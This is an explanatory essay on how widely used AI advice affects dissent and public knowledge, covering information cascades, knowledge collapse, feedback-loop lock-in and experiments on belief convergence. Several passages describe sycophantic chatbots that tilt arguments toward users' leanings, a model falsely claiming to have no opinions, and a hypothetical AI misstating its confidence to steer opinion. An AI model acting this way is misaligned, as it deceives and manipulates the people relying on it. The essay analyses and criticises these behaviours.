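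Smaller classes might raise earnings because each pupil gets more attention, there are fewer disruptions, or teachers return written work sooner. If all three play a part, a model that gave only the first explanation to 900 of every 1,000 people who asked would have told each of them something true. Only someone who compared their conversations would see that most people had been given the same explanation.

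If smaller classes do raise earnings, "they don't" is not a valid answer under this standard, so a model gets no credit for including the sceptics' view. It could score well by offering ten different arguments for "they do". A true minority view could also be marked wrong, because graders decide which answers are valid and may share the majority's mistake.

A wider range of methods could still help dissenters indirectly. A student who has learned several ways to estimate the effect of class size can more easily notice when two of them give different answers. This is a reason to want epistemic diversity in a model, though that diversity is not a substitute for someone who thinks the accepted answer is wrong.

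### Finding agreement or writing it

Developers also use AI to help groups find common ground. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that an AI should discover consensus among views people already hold, and that an AI that writes the consensus itself risks taking over their part in the process. If an AI produces the agreement, people may miss the learning that makes agreement valuable. Enríquez and colleagues also want AI to inform people's choices without pressing them towards a conclusion.

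Real projects blur this distinction, though it is clear in principle. In a project by Konya and colleagues, participants wrote statements about a policy and voted on each other's, and software picked out the ones that people on different sides supported. Enríquez and colleagues give this as an example of discovering common ground. Lazar and Manuali (2024) report in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that a language model then used those statements to write new policy proposals. The project therefore both found agreement and generated text for people to agree on.

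Generated statements can represent people well. Lazar and Manuali describe a method in which GPT-4 reads what participants have said and writes new statements that it predicts they will support. In a test, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". An AI that offers people such a statement as a draft they can reject leaves them more control than one that announces what they think. Lazar and Manuali still think language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, but that they can strengthen the informal debate around those decisions.

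Finding agreement doesn't protect dissent either. A search for statements with support on all sides will miss a claim that 300 people accept and 700 reject. Enríquez and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues showing that summaries written by language models systematically underrepresent minority views. They also report a finding by Braley and colleagues that people who saw how opinion was actually distributed moved closer to consensus across party lines, so even an accurate picture of opinion can change it. Minorities need somebody to record their objections separately, including those with no support from the other side.

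### Whether withholding a view is deceitful

Any rule that lets an AI hold back is open to the complaint that the AI is hiding something. Stray (2025) notes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts. OpenAI accepted part of this in 2025, when its list of possible forms of steering included concealing relevant facts, selectively omitting viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics.

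Declining to give an opinion need not deceive anyone. A teacher who won't tell her pupils how she votes misleads nobody, because they know she votes and is keeping her choice to herself. She would mislead them if she claimed to have no preference. Under OpenAI's 2025 examples, a model asked whether it believes in affirmative action could acceptably reply that it had no opinions on the subject and offer to present several perspectives. The claim to have no opinions is false if the model rates one side as more likely to be right. Anthropic's option of declining to share a view while admitting to having one avoids this problem.

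Selective silence can mislead even without a false statement. Suppose people learn that an AI usually gives its view when it is confident. If it then declines to answer a question about class size, they will think the question is open, even though the AI is 95% confident in an answer. To avoid this, a developer would have to say in advance which subjects the AI won't give opinions on, and the AI would have to stay silent on them whatever its opinion was.

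Some people also need the answer in order to act. A pregnant woman with HIV who asks whether nevirapine will help protect her baby should get a direct reply, even if the subject is politically contentious. An AI that follows the middle position can give her one, since it answers factual questions. The complaint applies more strongly to an AI that withholds its view on everything controversial, and it is one reason to prefer honest answers to silence.

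### When balance misleads

Presenting the minority's best case carries the opposite danger, that people will think the evidence is more evenly divided than it is. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler tested this by telling people how many experts took each side of various questions. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. On questions where the experts strongly agreed, people who read the comments thought there was less agreement than people who saw only the numbers did. An AI that states a credence of 0.95 and then gives a sceptic's eloquent argument could have the same effect.

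OpenAI's 2025 answer was to describe the strongest arguments for each position while giving each one attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. These aims can conflict. If the AI thought the sceptics about class size were 5% likely to be right and divided a 400-word answer accordingly, they would get 20 words, too few for their strongest argument. Acceptance and evidence can also differ, as they would if 70% of the public held a view that the AI thought 5% likely. It seems better for the AI to show how strong the evidence is by stating a probability, and to give the opposing argument as many words as it takes to explain.

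Stray proposes a different test, which he calls "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, the AI should give the answer that the highest possible percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage equal on both sides. Suppose 90% of believers but only 30% of sceptics call an answer fair when it includes the AI's estimate, while 75% of each group call it fair without the estimate. Under this test, the AI would leave the estimate out. In South Africa in 2000, the cause of AIDS was controversial because the president had made it so, and this kind of test could have led an AI to play down the scientific conclusion.

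Stray's test works better when applied only to the part of an answer that describes a sceptic's argument, because she can agree that the description is fair while rejecting the AI's conclusion. Developers could ask sceptics to grade the account of their own position and base the AI's estimate on the evidence. The grading would also catch an AI that weakened their argument to make its own side look good.

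The space an AI gives the other side should also depend on how settled the question is. Two good studies could reverse the AI's verdict on class size, so every full answer on that question should probably include the sceptics' case. On whether HIV causes AIDS, the AI can present the denialists' arguments only to people who ask about them, and explain what is wrong with each one. Koehler's result suggests that even a clear statement of the odds won't entirely prevent misunderstanding.

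### One answer given to a billion people

Nobody would call it steering when an honest answer changes one person's mind, but the same answer given to a billion people can change what a country believes. Suppose that half of the public asks the AI about class size each year and 80% of those who ask accept its answer. Each year, 40% of the people who disagreed with the AI would change their minds, and nobody would move the other way.

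| | Disagree with the AI at the start | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 300 | 180 | 23 |
| AI wrong | 700 | 420 | 54 |

The figures are per 1,000 people, and the rates are invented. The second row uses the average for questions that the AI gets wrong but most people initially got right. Within a year the mistake becomes the majority view, although the AI has only answered truthfully about what it thinks. A campaign that reached everyone with the same success rate would cut the 300 sceptics to 60 in its first year, while the honest answers take about three years to reduce their number nearly as much.

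Developers can foresee the total effect even if the AI doesn't intend it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accept that such effects count. Intention still matters to whether the AI has wronged or manipulated a particular person. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's idea of minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Anthropic lists scale among the ways Claude differs from a human professional, and adds that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

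Textbooks and encyclopedias also give one answer to millions of people. But a critic can buy the textbook, find the mistake and publish a correction citing the page. An AI repeats its mistake in private conversations, worded a little differently each time, and critics may not know how many people have heard it.

If the AI stayed silent, it would leave people with false beliefs on the 95% of questions where it is right, for no benefit. Developers could not solve the problem by training the AI to have no effect on anyone's beliefs, either. Stray points out that such an AI would lie to people to stop them from changing their minds.

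The position still holds as an account of how an AI should treat the person it is talking to. It is incomplete as a policy for a whole society, because a rule about single conversations can't control their combined effect. Its defenders have to give the AI some responsibility for that effect, but the obvious way of doing so would defeat the purpose. If the AI noticed that only 23 sceptics were left and began giving its credence as 0.80 to slow their decline, it would be lying to steer people.

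The additions therefore have to change how people receive the answer without changing the answer itself. On questions that people need to judge for themselves, the AI could ask for their estimate before giving its own. It could give its reasons before its conclusion and direct people to human-written sources, including the sceptics' best work. Enríquez and colleagues suggest offering several options instead of a single recommendation, and making AI help optional. People who have all heard the same answer can agree without adding any evidence, so some panels should make their judgements without consulting the AI, and developers might vary the advice that different people receive.

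People would have to do much of this work. An AI talking to one parent can't see how opinion is changing across the country, so researchers outside the company would have to track it, especially on questions where the AI later proves to have been wrong. Developers would also have to publish the rules their models follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that this openness gives more people something concrete to examine, question and improve. Estlund's objection applies to developers too. A company may know more than anyone else about how its model affects public debate, but that doesn't entitle it to decide alone how much disagreement a society should have.

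## Whether agreement with an accurate AI hides its errors

A thousand people's agreement that smaller classes raise earnings is strong evidence if each of them worked it out independently, but if they all took the answer from one AI, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the AI's answer alone. Someone who only counts how many people agree can't tell which happened.

### What independent judgements are worth

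Judgements are independent if their errors don't share a cause. People who judge independently can be very accurate as a group even if none of them is a good judge. If each person is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three people is right 78% of the time, and a vote of five is right 84% of the time. A vote of fifteen is right 95% of the time, which matches the AI in the running case, and a vote of 51 is right about 99.9% of the time.

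Real people do worse than this because they read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes. Suppose a misleading fact circulates about one question in ten, and people who have heard it are right only 30% of the time. They can still average 70% if they are right about 74% of the time on the other questions. But a majority vote of 15 people is now right on 89% of questions, and no crowd can do better than 90%, because the majority is wrong on the questions where a misleading fact circulates.

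Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, found signs of such shared causes in an experiment where people judged whether news stories were real. An AI had given a verdict on each of the 40 stories. People agreed with it only 12% of the time on one story and every time on another, and the variation between stories was about 3.3 times what chance would produce. About a third of the groups settled on the opposite of the AI's verdict, whether or not the AI was right. People's judgements are therefore not perfectly independent to begin with, and an AI that everyone consults adds another shared cause of error, probably a much stronger one.

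### How a shared answer keeps people's evidence off the record

Lu and colleagues built a mathematical model in which people judge a claim one after another. Each person has a private impression of whether the claim is true and sees earlier people's decisions, but not their impressions. The AI's answer is a shared signal, meaning that everyone sees the same answer before judging.

The model uses log-odds, a scale on which separate pieces of evidence can be added. A source that is right with probability *p* has a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which counts for or against the claim depending on what the source says. A person who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and an AI that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94. One answer from the AI therefore has about as much weight as the impressions of 3.5 such people.

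Suppose the AI says that smaller classes raise earnings and the first person's own impression is that they don't. Her total is 2.94 − 0.85 = 2.09, which is still positive, so she says yes. She would also have said yes if her impression had agreed with the AI, so the second person learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was in. He says yes too, as does everyone after him. Economists call this a cascade, a run of people who follow the public view whatever their own evidence suggests.

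The threshold is the accuracy of a single person, not the group's. If the AI is less accurate than that, a person whose impression conflicts with its answer follows the impression, and later people learn something from that choice. Once the AI reaches the threshold, nobody's private evidence enters the record. The effect depends on how accurate people believe the AI to be, so an AI that is right only 55% of the time can have the same effect if people trust it too much. Lu and colleagues found that in that case the crowd's accuracy falls from about 77% to about 55%.

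Each person in a cascade is reasoning correctly, because following the AI makes them more likely to be right. But four impressions that went against the AI would together outweigh it (4 × 0.85 = 3.4), and the group never finds out that four of its members had them.

An outside observer can also become far too confident. If ten people agree and the observer takes them for independent judges, the observer would put the chance that they are right at about 99.98%. The correct figure is 95%, because the only evidence behind all ten answers is the AI's, and the observer's error grows with each additional person who agrees.

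In the model, everyone has equally strong evidence, which makes cascades harder to break than they might be in practice. A school official who knew that the class-size records were falsified could have stronger evidence than the AI's answer, and she would speak up. So agreement with an accurate AI mainly hides weak evidence spread across many people, rather than strong evidence held by a few.

### What a group gains and loses by deferring

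People could keep judging for themselves by treating the AI as slightly less reliable than they are. If the first person's impression agrees with the AI, the two together start a cascade in the AI's favour. If it disagrees, the record leans slightly against the AI. A second impression against the AI then starts a cascade against it, while one in its favour returns the record to where it began.

If *q* is each person's accuracy, the crowd ends up agreeing with a correct AI with probability *q* / (1 − *q* + *q*²) and overturns a wrong one with probability *q*² / (1 − *q* + *q*²). When *q* is 0.7, these probabilities are about 89% and 62%. The second column below applies them to 1,000 questions. The third shows the results if 15 independent people wrote down their impressions before seeing the AI's answer or each other's, and someone then combined all the evidence with the correct weights.

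| Questions the crowd gets right | Everyone defers | People judge for themselves in turn | 15 people judge separately first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (950) | 950 | 842 | 947 |
| AI wrong (50) | 0 | 31 | 36 |
| Total | 950 | 873 | 983 |

When people judge for themselves, they correct 31 of the 50 errors that deference leaves in place, but they also reject 108 right answers, and the crowd's accuracy falls to 87%. In the earlier break-even calculation, this raises *r* from 0 to 0.62.

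If all errors are equally bad, deferring is better when the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues also consider cases where some errors are worse than others. If the crowd spreading a falsehood is ten times as bad as it missing a truth, the AI has to be right about 98% of the time before people should defer. For the 95% AI, deferring stops being better once that ratio exceeds about 3.5, because deferring saves 108 right answers and gives up 31 corrections. But any such ratio needs a justification. The crowd ends up believing something false both when it follows the AI into an error and when it wrongly overturns the AI, and it isn't obvious that the first is worse.

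Judging in turn does badly because people also copy each other. On average, only about two private impressions are recorded before a cascade of copying begins, so thousands of people judging in turn provide little more information than the first two. Collecting impressions separately avoids this and beats both other methods. However, the figure of 983 assumes that the 15 people's errors are independent of each other and of the AI's.

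The third method doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. The group needs a person to report when her own evidence pointed away from the AI's answer, and she can do so honestly while accepting that answer because she knows the AI is more accurate than she is.

Hiding the AI's answer would not be enough if people could still see one another's answers. Lu and colleagues simulated a delay in which the first people judged without the AI but saw earlier answers. These people followed the first person, as in a cascade without AI. Once a strong AI's answer appeared, everyone who came later followed it instead, but the recorded majority could still reflect the answer that the earlier people had copied.

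### What people did in the experiment

The data on news stories come from an earlier experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed. In each of 480 sequences, 11 people took turns judging whether a story was real or fake, and each could see the earlier judgements. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw the AI's verdict before forming their own impression, and in the last third they saw it afterwards.

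The AI was right on 75% of the stories, while people's own impressions were right on 51.5%, barely better than chance. People who knew this should have followed the AI every time, but the first person in a sequence agreed with it about 65% of the time. All 11 people in a sequence agreed with it in 4% of sequences if they saw the AI's verdict first and in 12% if they saw it later.

From these choices, Lu and colleagues estimated that people gave the AI's verdict about half the weight of their own impression, and gave each other's judgements even less. An AI verdict shown first had as much influence as the judgements of 6.1 earlier people, and one shown afterwards had as much as 3.5, which supports asking people for their own estimate first. People also differed widely. About 20% belonged to a group that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, and such people will follow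 it even when nobody else has spoken.

When the AI was right, the majority in each sequence was right 71% of the time. When it was wrong, the majority was right 33% of the time if people saw the verdict first and 38% if they saw it later. The figure for groups without an AI was about 54%, so having the AI made groups worse at noticing its mistakes. Overall, the AI raised the groups' accuracy from about 54% to about 62%, well short of the 75% they would have reached by copying it.

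People kept dissenting in this experiment because they underrated the AI. That protection for dissent would weaken as an AI earned a reputation for being right. The experiment can't show by how much, because its participants knew almost nothing about the stories. People who are right 70% of the time might hold on to their own impressions, and with better reason.

### Giving different people different answers

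Lu and colleagues used simulations to test a remedy in which a platform gives each person an answer from a different AI, instead of showing everyone the same answer. The AIs are equally accurate but make their errors independently. Some people then get the wrong answer and others the right one, and the crowd's judgements can reveal which answer is more common.

In one simulation, 60 people used an AI that was right 85% of the time. Some underrated it and others overrated it. With a single shared answer, the crowd was right 85% of the time and corrected 19% of the AI's errors. With separate answers, the crowd was right 99% of the time and corrected 99% of the AI's errors. When the AI was right only 60% of the time, separate answers still raised the crowd's accuracy from 77% to 88%.

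Another remedy was to consult an expert whenever a crowd took a long time to agree, since slow agreement is a sign that people's evidence conflicts with the AI's. This worked when people judged for themselves. But when many of them trust the AI too much, they agree at once, so the expert is rarely consulted. In the mixed crowd with the stronger AI, the expert was consulted in only 13% of cases.

The gains from varied answers depend on the errors being independent, and the errors of real systems probably aren't, because their training data are so similar. If 40 of the AI's 50 errors came from sources that every model shared, using different models could correct at most ten. Randomly altering some of one AI's answers wouldn't help either, because most people would still hear the original answers, including the mistakes, and a few would be told something the AI thought was false.

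The remedy therefore needs models that differ in what they learned and how they reason, and people who consult more than one of them or compare answers with someone who did. It also gives some people a worse answer than they could have had. Nobody would accept that for a drug dose, but it does much less harm on the question of class size, where no parent has to act on the answer right away.

### Why people might stop gathering evidence

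In the cascade model, people have evidence that they never reveal. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model of why they might not gather it at all. The model divides what a person needs for a good decision into general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and specific knowledge of the case at hand. For example, a head teacher deciding on class sizes needs to know both how class size affects learning and what her pupils are like.

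The argument runs as follows:

1. A person who works through a problem learns about her own case and also adds a little to general knowledge. A programmer who fixes a fault, for example, may post the solution online.
2. She makes the effort for the sake of her own case. The benefit to everyone else is a side effect that she doesn't take into account.
3. An AI that gives good advice about her case leaves her with less reason to make the effort.
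4. As people make less effort, less is added to general knowledge, while the world keeps changing and what people already know goes out of date.
5. With less general knowledge, specific knowledge is worth less, so people have even less reason to learn.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is high when the community's best estimate is close to the truth. From one period to the next it changes according to

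1 / *X*′ = 1 / (*X* + *new evidence*) + Σ²,

where *X*′ is the precision in the next period and Σ² is how much the world changes in between. If *X* is 10 and Σ² is 0.01, a community that learns nothing new drops to 9.1. It has to add about 1.1 units of evidence each period to stay at 10.

Whether knowledge can vanish depends on how strongly people's effort responds to reward, which economists call the elasticity of effort. The critical value is 4. Suppose knowledge falls to a tenth of its level in a community that already knows very little. The community then needs only about a hundredth of the effort to maintain what remains, but the reward for effort also falls, to about a third. If the elasticity is 4, people cut their effort to about a hundredth, which is just enough. If it is higher, they do less than the minimum, and knowledge shrinks towards zero.

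Above 4, a community's general knowledge can settle at a high level or fall to zero, depending on how much the community knows to start with. More accurate advice makes the fall to zero more likely, and beyond a certain accuracy it is the only possible outcome. Below 4, general knowledge doesn't fall to zero in this way, but more accurate advice still reduces it. In both cases people are best off with moderately accurate advice, because as accuracy rises, the loss of general knowledge eventually outweighs the gain from better advice.

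### What the collapse depends on

An elasticity above 4 means that halving the reward for learning would cut effort to less than a sixteenth of its original level. That is a very strong response, and nobody has measured whether people behave this way. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that doctors, lawyers and engineers have other reasons to keep learning, such as licences, liability and reputation. They expect the elasticity to differ a great deal between fields. The trap is more plausible for someone who learns only to finish a task and whose work nobody checks.

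The best evidence that any of this is happening comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. Other programmers can't learn from answers that are no longer posted. But programmers may be having the same discussions in private chats or on company pages, and some may be spending the time AI saves them on harder, unsolved problems. A count of questions on one site doesn't show whether either is happening.

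The model also assumes that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, and that the AI supplies only specific knowledge. But the AI in the running case answers a general question, whether smaller classes raise earnings. Kallel and El Louadi consider this assumption the most open to challenge, and cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has added a great deal to what biologists know. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are also general knowledge. An AI could also make human effort more productive by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

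Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that improves general knowledge. If the AI does so by pooling what people have learned, their conclusion holds as long as the pooling doesn't improve too quickly compared with the advice. If the AI generates its own evidence, knowledge can no longer fall to zero, but better advice still makes it settle at a lower level.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins says she thinks the model leaves out the people who would prevent a collapse. Everyone in it is the same age, lives for one period and learns only for private gain. Real communities include older experts who teach and correct others. In human evolution, grandmothers past childbearing age similarly looked after the young and passed on what they knew. Older experts still have a reason to teach when an AI gives novices good advice. Even a few of them would keep adding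 to general knowledge, so it would no longer settle at zero.

The mathematics supports Robbins on this, because the experts' contribution enters the equation in the same way as the AI's own evidence. Their contribution prevents knowledge from vanishing but doesn't guarantee that much of it survives. Older experts learned by doing the routine work that AI now does for novices, so a profession that stops training beginners will run out of older experts after a generation. The same is true of well-informed dissenters. A sceptic about class size who can find a flaw in a study probably learned how by analysing data that an AI would now analyse for her.

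### Limiting the accuracy of advice

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add random errors to the AI's advice so that people still have a reason to learn. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any government could do this. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that did so alone would fall behind the others. They think limits on particular professions are more realistic, since many already have rules about what advice people may give.

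A cap on precision would be hard to set correctly even if governments agreed to it. Where the trap exists and the community is very large, the best level of precision is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator aiming for the best level would therefore be close to causing collapse, with no measurement of the level at which it happens. The errors would also harm people, so a cap that made sense for essay writing would be indefensible for medical advice.

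Acemoglu and colleagues found another policy that doesn't have this drawback. In their model, helping people share and combine what they have learned always makes them better off and makes collapse less likely. That could mean paying people to write up what they find, or building better public archives. Kallel and El Louadi also prefer this approach.

### An AI that learns from the people it advises

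So far the AI's answer has come from outside the group, but in practice developers train models partly on what people write, and people write what they have learned from the models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop. In its setup, everyone starts with one piece of evidence and receives no more. People then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to and towards the output of an AI, which is an average of everyone's beliefs. They all end up agreeing, and the paper examines whose evidence most influences the belief they come to share.

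Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority group, and everyone is five times as likely to be linked to a member of their own group as to someone outside it. Each person's evidence is equally good, so the majority should have 67% of the influence on the final belief. Without an AI it has 76%, because its members keep hearing their own views repeated. Suppose people also use a shared AI, giving its output half the weight in each update, and the AI gives half the weight to its own previous output. If 90% of its training data comes from the majority, the majority's influence rises to 86%. If the data represent the two groups in proportion to their size, the majority's influence falls to 69%. A shared AI can therefore bring a minority's influence closer to its proper share than conversation alone does, depending on how developers weight the data.

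Developers don't know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether one set of weights could improve matters across a wide range of cases. Some weights do if the AI updates slowly, but practically none do if it updates faster than a certain threshold, because it keeps relearning beliefs that it has just influenced. Giving extra weight to the minority helps if the groups are moderately separate, but can make things worse if they mix freely or hardly at all.

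They also compare a single AI with several local ones, each trained on people with first-hand evidence about one topic. The local AIs make beliefs about every topic more accurate than they would be with no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate. For class size, this would favour a system that learned mainly from teachers and education researchers over one that learned from everybody.

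This result depends partly on how the model defines a global system, which has to give each group the same weight on every topic. A large language model could instead learn to rely on nurses for questions about hospital wards and on farmers for questions about soil. It would then have some of the advantages of local systems, though a mistake about whom to believe would still reach everybody.

### When old evidence comes back as new

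*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop that can lead people to a false belief even if new evidence keeps arriving. Lock-in means that a belief becomes dominant and stays that way. In the paper's model, several people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. They each keep taking new measurements, tell an AI their current beliefs, and receive its summary of everyone's beliefs.

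The model depends on people double-counting evidence. Each person treats the AI's summary as independent evidence, although it already contains what she told the AI earlier. She becomes more confident, reports that confidence to the AI, and hears it back in the next summary.

Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI. Each time beliefs pass from people to the AI and back, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is less than 1, the old evidence loses weight with each round, new measurements eventually outweigh it, and people reach the truth. If the factor is more than 1, the old evidence keeps gaining weight. At 1.1, a piece of evidence counts for about 2.6 times its proper weight after ten rounds and 117 times after 50. Errors in the first few measurements then outweigh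 everything people learn later, and the whole group becomes certain of something false.

A group of 100 people passes the threshold if both weights are just above 0.1, which doesn't take much trust. But this assumes the AI adds people's beliefs together as if each were new evidence. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/100, and lock-in would require people to give the AI's view more weight than their own, which they might well do with an AI that was right 95% of the time. People could avoid the problem by remembering that the AI had learned from them, and developers could exclude from the training data whatever people had picked up from the AI. Both are difficult in practice, because few people keep track of where their opinions came from.

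Qiu and colleagues ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four topics from a debating forum. Another copy summarised their opinions and played a trusted authority. On all four topics, the opinions became much more alike and converged near one end of the range. This shows that the loop can occur when language models exchange text, as well as in a mathematical model. It is only weak evidence about people, who can weigh what an authority tells them against their own experiences.

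### The evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year and measured the diversity of concepts in what the users wrote, mainly concepts from morality, politics and religion.

If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. People may have moved different kinds of work to different models, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

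A second test looked at the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, which OpenAI would have trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches that could be studied. Other measures gave weaker results for one of the three. Among the most active users, tracked individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after a switch, but only two of the effects were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

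The data record what people typed into a chatbot, not what they believed. Someone who stops asking about religion may have found a better use for the program. Other things could also have changed around the same dates, and the study had no randomly chosen group that kept the old version. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. It is consistent with a loop that narrows what people think about, but it can't show that anyone became stuck in a false belief.

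### An AI with evidence of its own

An AI can learn some things without relying on people's opinions, by running a program, checking a proof, analysing a school system's raw records, or comparing its forecasts with what happened. Qiu and colleagues mention abilities that don't come from humans as one force that could prevent lock-in.

In the general version of the model, the group still locks in above the threshold even if every participant, including the AI, keeps taking measurements, because echoes of old evidence grow faster than any steady supply of new facts. Access to evidence helps if it leads the AI to give less weight to what its users believe. Suppose 100 people each give the AI a weight of 0.15, and it gives each of them 0.1. The weight of old evidence is then multiplied by 1.5 on each round trip between the people and the AI. If the AI starts to rely mainly on its own measurements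 and halves the weight it gives to people, the multiplier falls to 0.75, and the group finds the truth.

The companion model of Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that no new evidence arrives after the start, so its results apply best to questions on which little new evidence arrives. They apply less to the question of class size, and hardly at all to forecasts whose outcomes are soon known.

Of these problems, the cascade is the hardest to solve with better evidence. In that model, people are right to follow the AI because it already has evidence that doesn't come from the crowd. If it later analyses a new study and changes its answer, the crowd changes too, so any mistake the AI can find itself will be corrected, probably faster than people would have corrected it. The mistakes that remain are those its own evidence can't expose, such as one caused by a school system recording planned class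 sizes instead of actual ones. An AI could check those records repeatedly without noticing the problem. A teacher who had 34 pupils in a class listed as 22 would know the record was wrong, but in the model she accepts the AI's answer like everyone else, and nobody asks her what she saw.

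## Whether AI advice makes opinions converge, and on what

Cascades and feedback loops can hide an AI's errors only if people's opinions move towards its answers. Williams predicts that chatbots will draw the public towards expert opinion, while Brady and Finkel predict that chatbots will drive people further apart. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions, but they have measured different kinds of similarity that are easy to confuse.

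Suppose 1,000 parents each ask a chatbot whether smaller classes raise earnings. The results could be alike in three ways:

- Sameness of wording: the replies use the same phrases and the same structure.
- Sameness of information: the replies make the same claims, in whatever words.
- Sameness of belief: the parents come to hold the same opinion.

Any of these can occur without the others. A thousand identical replies could leave the parents as divided as before if half of them distrust chatbots. The replies could also all differ, each making its own argument for small classes, and still convince everyone. Only sameness of belief removes dissenters, although sameness of information may keep other people from hearing facts that would make them doubt.

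There is plenty of evidence that language models produce similar wording. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often struggle to produce varied, human-like creative writing. But similar wording matters little for dissent, since people can express different views in the same flat prose. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that even repetitive content is harmless in itself, because training that makes a model more accurate can also make its answers more alike. On this view, the harm begins when people stop encountering other perspectives.

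### Decisions after a short chat

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether AI advice makes people's decisions more alike. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and judging a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

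In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases, they then decided without any AI. In another third, they talked to an ordinary chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before deciding. In the rest, they talked to a more sycophantic chatbot that was instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

Without a chat, the average decisions of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimates showed convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only ten of those effects were even marginally significant. Divergence was marginally significant in one task, which was about how much people would pay for coffee.

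Most of the disagreement therefore remained. If half the participants lean each way and the variation within each half stays the same, narrowing the gap between the halves by a fifth reduces the overall spread of decisions by only about 5%.

The result surprised researchers in the field. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's opinions further apart. The survey drew their attention to sycophancy just before this question, which may have made them more pessimistic.

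The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect this and correct for it. A parent who knows that a chatbot always shifts its estimate ten points towards her view can undo the shift and still learn something. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others.

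With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations favoured the user, and the convergence almost disappeared, though people still moved no further apart than they had without AI. This gives some support to Matthews's worry about sycophancy, but ordinary chatbots would have to become much more sycophantic to cancel out the convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024.

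### What the decisions converged on

Some of the tasks had correct answers, and on those the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The gain is small, but it means people were converging partly on the truth. Convergence was also greater in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised more arguments against the user's leaning. These correlations only suggest that information was the cause.

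Decisions converged about as much on tasks with no correct answer, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, as on tasks with one. After talking to the chatbot, participants were more confident that they had made the best choice for themselves. The experiment can't show whether they had come to understand their own preferences better or had moved towards whatever the chatbot tended to recommend.

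The study also measured decisions made minutes after a single conversation, and didn't test for lasting change in anyone's beliefs. Someone can revise a number after a conversation without changing her mind about the underlying question. Participants also rated how sure they were that the right answer lay in one direction or the other, and the gap between the two sides narrowed by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

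The tasks also had little to do with people's political or religious identities. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Rathje and colleagues, who found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised political issues.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The ordinary chatbot in that experiment had no instructions about what people should decide, but in other experiments researchers have told an AI which way to move people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their beliefs with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each of them personalised counterevidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A person who had rated a theory at 80 out of 100 would typically drop to about 64, which is still closer to belief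 than to disbelief.

The exact figures are now less certain. *Science* later attached Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* to the article. Phelan explains that the screening criteria in the article didn't match those in the analysis, and that problems with the public data made some values hard to reproduce. The study's data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs* (2024), has included correction files since September 2026, and its description now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses.

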